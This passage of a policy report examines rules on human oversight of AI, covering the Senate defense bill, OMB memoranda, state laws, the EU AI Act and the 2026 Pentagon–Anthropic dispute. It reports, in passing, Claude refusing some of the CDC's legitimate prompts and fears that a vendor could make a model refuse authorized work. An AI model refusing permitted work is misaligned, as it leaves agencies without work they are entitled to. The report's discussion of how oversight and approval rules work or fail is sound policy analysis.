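Congress could put human judgment into statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add detail that the directive lacks. Autonomous weapons and military AI systems would have to:

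- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or end an action
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give the people in control enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Senate bill would also write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be responsible for checking that the weapons work, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks without incorporating human judgment, but doesn't define that judgment. Like the directive, the bill doesn't require a person to approve each target.

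It is firmer on nuclear weapons and would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. This ban is narrower than the 2024 Framework's rule, which also covered critical steps in informing the president. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

If the directive became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive its requirements, because the board can waive only those that don't come from a statute, and a future secretary could not rewrite it alone. The House committee's version, which Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported in early June, tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more of the content to the department.

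The Senate's provisions may not survive. Liang described their path through Congress as uncertain. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to both committees, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the measure by its Senate bill number, which suggests it had not yet become law.

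### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee also wanted a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced one on September 30, 2026, under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology, which is again a problem of adoption speed.

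Project Agincourt, the team building the command, plans to have it partly operational by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) explains in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that such a command needs authorization from Congress. The team's leaders wrote in their November 30 memo that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. They described the mission as rapidly building affordable unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost.

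That mission doesn't require removing human approval, but large numbers of drones could make approval harder to keep. If 25 operators control 500 armed drones, each must watch 20. The Pentagon would then have to find more operators, attack more slowly or rely more on preset limits, even if nobody had set out to make decisions faster.

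## Rules on human oversight of civilian AI

In 2025 the Trump administration weakened some of the rules on human oversight of AI in civilian federal agencies but kept the general duty of oversight. Officials said they wanted faster adoption, less bureaucracy, lower costs and a stronger American AI industry. They did not argue that civilian agencies must decide faster than an opponent. Some states and the European Union have written rules requiring private companies to involve a person in decisions, and politicians have tried to override or postpone several of these rules.

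### How M-25-21 changed M-24-10

In March 2024, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the Biden administration's rules in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memorandum required agencies to follow minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which combines AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one category, high-impact AI.

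| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Agencies must identify what AI may not do without additional human oversight | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Required for those actions if a person can't step in at once | Required "when practicable" and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Operators | Training and oversight must combat automation bias | Training and oversight must help operators interpret outputs and manage risks |
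| Notice | Agencies must tell people when AI use leads to an adverse decision about them | No general duty |
| Appeal | Human consideration where practicable, or another form of human oversight if no appeal is possible | Timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" |
| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Waiver | Allowed if a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Allowed on the same grounds |
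| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions |

The most important requirement removed was the duty to identify what AI may not do alone. Suppose a benefits office has an agent that can request documents, approve claims, reject claims and demand repayment. M-24-10 would have required the office to decide which of these actions needed additional human oversight. The office might have chosen rejections and repayment demands, and an inspector could then have checked whether the agent ever took either action alone. The Executive Office of the President now requires only "suitable" oversight. The office could still list the actions that need additional oversight, but it could also argue that a supervisor's weekly look at the totals is suitable.

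Neither memorandum required a person to approve every action. Under M-24-10, "additional human oversight" could have meant a supervisor with a veto. Young also accepted that some civilian software must act at machine speed, giving the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately, without waiting for a person, to prevent harm. The agency still had to decide who would oversee the mechanism and be accountable for it. By 2024, civilian officials had therefore accepted machine speed for safety reasons, without relying on the military argument about opponents.

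M-24-10 required agencies to build a fail-safe for actions where a person couldn't practicably intervene in time. The new clause applies to high-impact AI in general, but an agency can avoid the duty by showing that a fail-safe is impracticable or doesn't fit its existing practices.

### Appeals, opt-outs and waivers

Appeals survived better than the other protections for individuals. M-24-10 required them only for AI that affected rights, while M-25-21 extends them to all high-impact AI. However, OMB dropped the requirement for another form of human oversight when an appeal is impossible, and the general duty to notify people when AI leads to an adverse decision. Someone who loses a benefit may still receive a letter under other laws, but if it doesn't mention AI, she may not know to ask whether the software misread her pay records.

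An appeal may also succeed too late to prevent harm. A person whose housing aid stops on the first of the month may win her appeal on the twentieth, after missing a rent payment.

The opt-out had let people choose a human alternative to the AI decision. Agencies didn't have to offer this choice for AI they used solely to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations, and a chief AI officer could waive the requirement if it would cause the agency undue hardship. M-25-21 mentions opting out only for pilot programs. The change was a loss for people who preferred a human decision, although the exceptions make it hard to know how many would have received one.

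OMB kept the waiver rules nearly unchanged. In both versions, the chief AI officer must make a written determination for the specific system, can't delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, although Brookings presented public disclosure as a new requirement. Brookings's description of the two memoranda as largely continuous is more accurate, at least for testing, impact assessments and governance. The clauses that specify what a person must do changed more.

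### Ways out of the high-impact category

An agency doesn't need a waiver if it can keep a system out of the high-impact category, and M-25-21 made that easier. Both M-24-10 and M-25-21 list uses that OMB presumes to be sensitive. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use didn't meet the definition. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees it on request. Agencies must still publish a summary.

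Pilot programs can also be exempt from the minimum practices. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, which must be of "limited scale and duration", and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum number of people or months. A six-month trial on 5,000 benefit claims might qualify, and a claimant wrongly rejected in it would lose as much money as in a permanent program.

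However, OMB's M-25-21 provides that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules simply by placing a clerk between the software and the applicant.

Federal hiring shows why the meaning of "principal basis" matters. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for hiring or pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's HR agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But if software ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the ranking alone determines the outcome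 for the other 380, even though it formally supports the manager.

*OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) presents the same advice as an effort to make hiring faster. This civilian argument for faster decisions could reduce the oversight that applicants receive. An agency could want to fill jobs sooner without any military example.

### The reasons officials gave

OMB instructed agencies in M-25-21 to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", save taxpayers' money and favor American AI products. It also wanted officials throughout each agency to be able to accept risks, so that "swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". The memorandum's broad aims include national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

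The public announcements were similar. The White House promised that agencies would become more "agile, cost-effective, and efficient" and that the change would strengthen America's global dominance in AI. In a White House (2025) statement, Lynne Parker of the president's science office said removing restrictions would support a competitive American market. Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in adoption.

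These reasons mostly concern adoption speed, cost and competition. They explain why OMB wanted fewer requirements overall, but not why it removed the opt-out or the duty to identify actions that AI may not take alone. OMB may have considered the cost of an opt-out, which requires an agency to keep staff who can handle cases without AI, but it didn't give this reason in the memorandum.

The word "dominance" is the strongest sign of spillover in these texts, since it presents civilian adoption as part of an international contest. The evidence for a more specific military influence is weak. OMB made the cuts nine months before Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", so his strategy can't have caused them. NSPM-11 later treated M-25-21 as an example for the national security agencies.

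### No separate OMB rules for agents

OMB had issued no memorandum specifically on AI agents by early July 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda then went up to M-26-15, and none of the titles mentioned agents. The only one with AI in its title since M-25-21 and its companion on purchasing was M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It covers contracts for language models and requires agencies to let users report outputs that violate its principles on bias, but it doesn't specify when an agent must ask before acting.

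M-25-21 applies to agents because it defines AI to include fully autonomous systems. But an agent that sorts an office's incoming mail probably isn't subject to the oversight duty, unless the sorting becomes a principal basis for a serious decision, such as ruling that a claimant missed a deadline.

Even where the duty applies, an agency needs people to carry it out. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, called the human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted agents to do the work with minimal privileges and report back, while the department continuously monitored its networks. In this report's terms, he proposed replacing prior approval with preset limits and supervision.

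Rojas cited cuts in staff and contract support, not speed or rivalry. He also called for more AI regulation, citing threats from Russia and China. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop and compared handing power to AI with giving a gun to a child. Two officials' remarks don't show what their departments do. But Rojas's explanation fits the common-cause account better than spillover, because an office that loses half its reviewers has the same problem as one whose workload doubles.

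### Federal standards for agent identity

A rule requiring a person's approval is hard to enforce if a computer can't distinguish the person from the agent. Suppose an employee gives an agent her password and it orders $4,000 of equipment. The log shows her name, but not whether she approved the order or knew about it. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on this problem.

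In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's cybersecurity center. They use "authorization" in the computer-security sense, for the rights a system grants to a user or program. An agent may have the right to place orders even if no person has approved a particular order. They therefore asked how to link an agent's identity to a human's for "human-in-the-loop" approvals, and how to keep evidence connecting each action to the person who authorized it.

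The draft doesn't specify which actions need approval. Booth and colleagues want systems to handle arrangements ranging from controlled human approval to autonomous action. They propose to start with agents that organizations run themselves, because an organization has more control over its own agents than over outside ones. The planned practice guide, with working examples, would help a company enforce an approval rule it had already chosen but wouldn't require it to choose one.

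The project is at an early stage. Comments on the draft closed on April 2, 2026, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. The cybersecurity center has released a summary of the responses and plans to publish a fuller project description. Like the NCCoE project, a January 2026 request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate part of NIST, is not a rule. It asked the public how to secure AI agents, to help that center develop guidelines.

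Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, two members of the identity project, warn in the NIST blog post *Back to the Future* that an agent that asks for approval too often can cause "consent fatigue", in which its user learns to click "allow" without reading. The log then records an approval that provides little accountability. They compare the excessive prompts with a known attack in which a criminal who has a stolen password sends login requests until the tired owner accepts one.

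Fisher and Galluzzo mention one possible remedy, an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions. A user might approve a plan to read three specified files, draft a report and save it in one folder. The agent would then need further approval only to depart from the plan, for example by emailing the report to a customer. For security reasons, this replaces several prior approvals with one preset limit. It works only if the user understands the plan and the software prevents departures from it. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that standards for this problem may not yet exist.

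### State laws that require a person

State laws cover private companies that the OMB memoranda don't, and a few are stricter about what the human reviewer must do. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, comes close to requiring prior human approval in one narrow field. A health insurer may use AI to help review requests for care, and can let it approve a routine scan, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary.

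This arrangement has professionals review the decisions most likely to hurt the patient if they are wrong. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its software recommends refusing 80, professionals must examine those 80. A wrong refusal may delay someone's treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

California's privacy regulator uses a broader approach for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, with compliance for automated decisions due by January 2027. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

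If nobody does this, the business must generally tell people it uses the technology and let them opt out. In some cases it can offer an appeal to a qualified person instead. A lender can't avoid these duties by having a clerk click "approve" on every recommendation. The definition is stricter than "suitable" oversight, although a regulator would still need records or testimony to find out whether the clerk considered anything else.

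Colorado's 2024 AI act took a third approach by relying on appeals. It was to give people a chance to appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment and insurance, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while it argued over revisions, so the original text may not reflect a Colorado employer's current duties.

These examples suggest that civilian approval rules are not weakening everywhere. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules while companies were adopting AI quickly and military officials were calling for more speed. But none of the three covers every action an agent takes, and a retailer's refund agent would usually fall outside all of them.

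### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal preemption means that national law displaces conflicting state law. In 2025, the House passed a bill that included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The administration then tried other methods, including an order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, the date of M-26-04. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes the order as an attempt to limit states' authority to regulate AI.

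The executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and sought to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, which an executive order can't repeal.

The president argued that fifty different sets of rules would make compliance expensive, especially for start-ups. He also said that some laws would reach beyond the state that passed them, and that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. His closest point to the military argument was that the country is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, but he didn't argue in the order that human review makes individual decisions too slow.

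Human review could still disappear as a side effect. For example, a court that struck down a whole AI act because of its discrimination provisions could also end the right to appeal to a person. This would be spillover if judges or legislators accepted the race with adversaries as the reason, but the cost of complying with many state laws would be enough reason for companies to support preemption.

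The administration still preferred cooperating with companies in September 2026, when it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary accord might include strong commitments, but a patient couldn't rely on it as she can on a statute that reserves a decision for a physician.

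### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit than either OMB memorandum about what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which M-25-21 no longer mentions.

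A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that buys software with a good override button would not meet this duty if the person assigned to oversee it wasn't allowed to press the button.

Article 14 generally does not specify whether people must approve a system's actions in advance or supervise it, but the oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The article is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, border control, migration or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

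The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This keeps the military need for speed out of the civilian rule, which is consistent with the containment account, but it also means the rule doesn't protect anyone from a military system. According to the act's preamble, a military system later used for civilian purposes comes under the act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. The law would then require a conformity assessment at the point of civilian use, which partly answers the worry that such systems reach civilian life without one. However, the new user might not recognize the duty or have enough technical information to meet it.

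Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses on August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest because, it said, technical standards were late and companies needed simpler rules. If the later dates hold, an employer could use a hiring system for up to 16 months longer before Article 14 applied. This would delay the human oversight requirement for reasons of cost and readiness, without changing its wording.

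### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

All these rules assume that people can oversee AI well enough to make a difference. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, disputes this in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people for tasks that, according to research, they do poorly. People may accept bad recommendations or override good ones, and giving them the final decision doesn't by itself correct either tendency.

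Green also argues that weak oversight can do harm. A benefits agency may adopt software that wrongly accuses people of fraud and make it seem acceptable by pointing to the caseworker who reviews each accusation. When an innocent person loses her income, managers and vendors can blame the caseworker for missing an error that the caseworker had little chance of catching.

Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the caseworker. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. If the agency can't show that caseworkers catch false accusations, their signatures shouldn't count as a reason to adopt the software.

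Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules rarely rely on a reviewer alone. M-25-21 also requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review and monitoring, and agencies must stop using systems that don't comply. An appeal can add information that the software never had, such as a hospital letter explaining why a claimant missed an appointment. And people's mistakes don't justify leaving a worse system unsupervised. These are good reasons to keep human review, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands that a particular review works.

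By that standard, one of the smaller changes in M-25-21 matters more than it seems to. Young had required agencies to make sure that the "human-based components of the system effectively manage risks". OMB removed those words, which were the clearest instruction to make sure human oversight works, along with the reference to automation bias. Agencies must still train and assess operators, so a careful agency could continue to measure how well they catch mistakes.

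A surviving oversight clause therefore doesn't prove that the oversight is effective. Suppose a benefits office ran the planted-error test that Reid and colleagues recommend, and its reviewers approved 40 of the 50 planted wrongful rejections. The office would have a person reviewing every decision and would still miss 80% of the errors.

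## Government contracts and the Anthropic dispute

Contracts are the most direct way for defense policy to affect AI models that civilians also use, because a company that wants the military's business may have to change its terms or its product. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over such terms in public and then in two courts. The dispute soon spread to civilian agencies, many of which stopped using Claude. It was mainly about whether a company may restrict how customers use its model, which is a separate question from whether a person approves the model's actions.

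### The two limits Anthropic wanted to keep

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed history of the relationship. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

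Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. While the prohibitions were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted assurances on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had already accepted Anthropic's limits on both.

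Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, though a better model could answer that objection. The company limited Claude's use for surveillance because it believed AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that concern stronger.

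Hegseth objected to a supplier setting any limits at all. His January 2026 strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

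Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply chain label, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

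He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, it challenged the president's and Hegseth's orders and a designation under a law on national security systems. In Washington, it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) described that act in its brief as a different statutory authority.

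In early rulings, the California court blocked the government's measures on March 26, but the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

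At the appeals hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She also said the Pentagon used the designation because it had to act quickly. This argument was about how fast the department could deal with a supplier, not how fast commanders or software make decisions. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a vendor can simply stop buying from it.

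On August 27 the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what procurement law allows. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory for the company.

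The technical evidence was important to Judge Lin's decision. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever vendor it likes, but not that it could impose these penalties.

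The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

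The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. They also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Evidence that Anthropic can't change a deployed model does little to address fears about how it might train the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce that risk by testing each new Claude model before use, although tests can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions. But every AI company trains its models before delivering them, so the government's concession in California makes it hard to explain why Anthropic needed a special label, unless its willingness to refuse a contract term is a reason for distrust.

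The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, but contractors may still be able to use it elsewhere. In the California case, the Justice Department said they could use Claude commercially or for other federal work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

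On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the Pentagon could still win a rehearing.

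### Restricting a use and approving an action

A vendor's restriction on use and an operator's approval of an action can each exist without the other. A contract might allow "any lawful use" while a commander requires an officer to approve every strike. Another contract might ban autonomous weapons while the model it covers sorts thousands of maintenance records a day without anyone approving the results.

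Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare overlaps with human authorization because it requires a person to remain involved in some way whenever the model contributes to an attack. Without the limit, human involvement would depend on Directive 3000.09 and on what commanders choose to require. The limit on surveillance doesn't require human involvement, and a program that monitors millions of Americans would still be mass surveillance even if officials personally approved every search.

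Michael blurred the distinction in the memo that justified the designation. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which suggests company executives signing off on military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Michael later said he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said under oath that the company had never expressed interest in an approval role, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

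If Michael's account is right, the telephone call would have been a form of prior approval by a company. The Pentagon would have had good reason to reject it, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't wait for someone in San Francisco to answer. This is the one point in the dispute where the military argument about decision speed clearly applies. Even so, the call would have loosened a ban, because the use would otherwise have remained forbidden.

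Neither side's case depended on removing an operator's approval. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has said people make the final decisions when it uses AI in the war with Iran. Those people may not have enough time and information to decide well, and neither keeping nor lifting a vendor's ban would solve that problem.

### Contract terms in NSPM-11

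In June 2026 President Trump used NSPM-11 to make part of the Pentagon's position general policy for national security agencies. The agencies must use "contractual clauses or other means" to enforce the memorandum's rule that no vendor may disable or materially modify a system without the government's approval.

The White House extended the threat of termination for repeated violations to cover contracts on which a company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate a contract for default, when the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year, for example for an urgent operation or testing, and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

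For Claude Gov, the ban on disabling or modifying a system would have changed little, because Anthropic already had no access to deployed models. The ban matters more for a vendor that runs a model on its own servers and updates it every few weeks, because that vendor could no longer cut off the service and would need permission for any significant change.

Limits on a vendor's ability to change its AI system could help or harm human approval. Suppose an agency's AI purchasing agent asks an official to confirm each order. The vendor could not quietly remove that step in a routine update, a protection that few civilian customers have. But if the vendor discovered that the agent sometimes placed orders without waiting for the official's answer, it might need the government's permission to install a fix, and the fault would continue in the meantime.

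It is less clear whether NSPM-11 prohibits usage limits like Anthropic's. It does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", and a contractual promise that a company can't enforce is hardly a capability to prevent use. Crowell & Moring nonetheless reads the termination provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An official who shared that reading could probably end a contract for convenience without proving that the company had done anything wrong.

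Two former officials discuss this gap in the Council on Foreign Relations article *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what it may be used for. He wants Congress to decide. Michael Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but asks how the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

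Nguyen's question matters more to human authorization than the ban on disabling systems does. If Congress required human involvement in lethal decisions, a vendor's own ban would add little protection. Until it does, "any lawful use" leaves the matter mostly to the Pentagon's own rules.

### "Any lawful purpose" in civilian contracts

The dispute reached civilian agencies within hours, because the president's order covered the whole government. The General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for federal agencies. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the Treasury, the health department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others soon dropped or suspended it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

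A dispute over weapons and surveillance thus affected civilian purchasing and changed the software that civil servants used for ordinary work. This doesn't show that anyone weakened human approval. A Treasury employee who checked Claude's drafts before sending them could check another model's drafts just as carefully.

GSA's draft contract clause came closer to changing civilian rules. The agency published it on March 6, 2026, a week after the president's order. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers were to insert the clause whenever they bought AI capabilities. The clause would have granted the irrevocable "any lawful" license and, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), overridden the seller's commercial terms.

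Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the draft went further than a license and would have forbidden an AI system to refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Civilian agencies had a non-military reason to want this. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous diseases, used the commercial version of Claude. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

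The timing still suggests that the Pentagon's demand influenced the GSA's draft AI clause. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the clause in the context of the Anthropic dispute. But the draft is dated February 2026, so officials may have been writing it before the president's order.

GSA took comments on the clause until April 3, according to *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026). Companies objected to the clause's reach as well as to the license. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to answer for its AI supplier's compliance with every provision, even though it uses the supplier's model under standard terms that it can't negotiate. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, wanted the clause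 to cover only AI that makes decisions or directly produces what the government is buying. The Coalition would have excluded commercial tools with AI built in and AI that only helps a contractor do its work.

On June 17, GSA published a revised clause that dropped the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. The government could use a system only for the purposes and work defined in the contract, and would get only commercially available features. If a benefits office bought a model to summarize claims, the license alone would not allow the office to use the model to decide them. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that contractors would receive written notice and a chance to correct a problem before the government could terminate for cause.

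Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that the revised clause was still only a proposal, and it is uncertain whether GSA has since adopted it. On the central term, civilian officials proposed language very like the Pentagon's, then withdrew it within four months. This sequence supports the spillover account through the drafting stage and the containment account after that. It also suggests that suppliers can resist a civilian agency's terms more successfully than the Pentagon's, perhaps because many companies objected to the GSA draft together.

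### OpenAI, Google and other suppliers

Hegseth's instruction to include "any lawful use" applied to every company selling AI services to the Pentagon, so OpenAI, Google and others faced the same demand as Anthropic. He told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was pressuring a supplier when he said this. Neither his remark nor his instruction shows what each company eventually signed.

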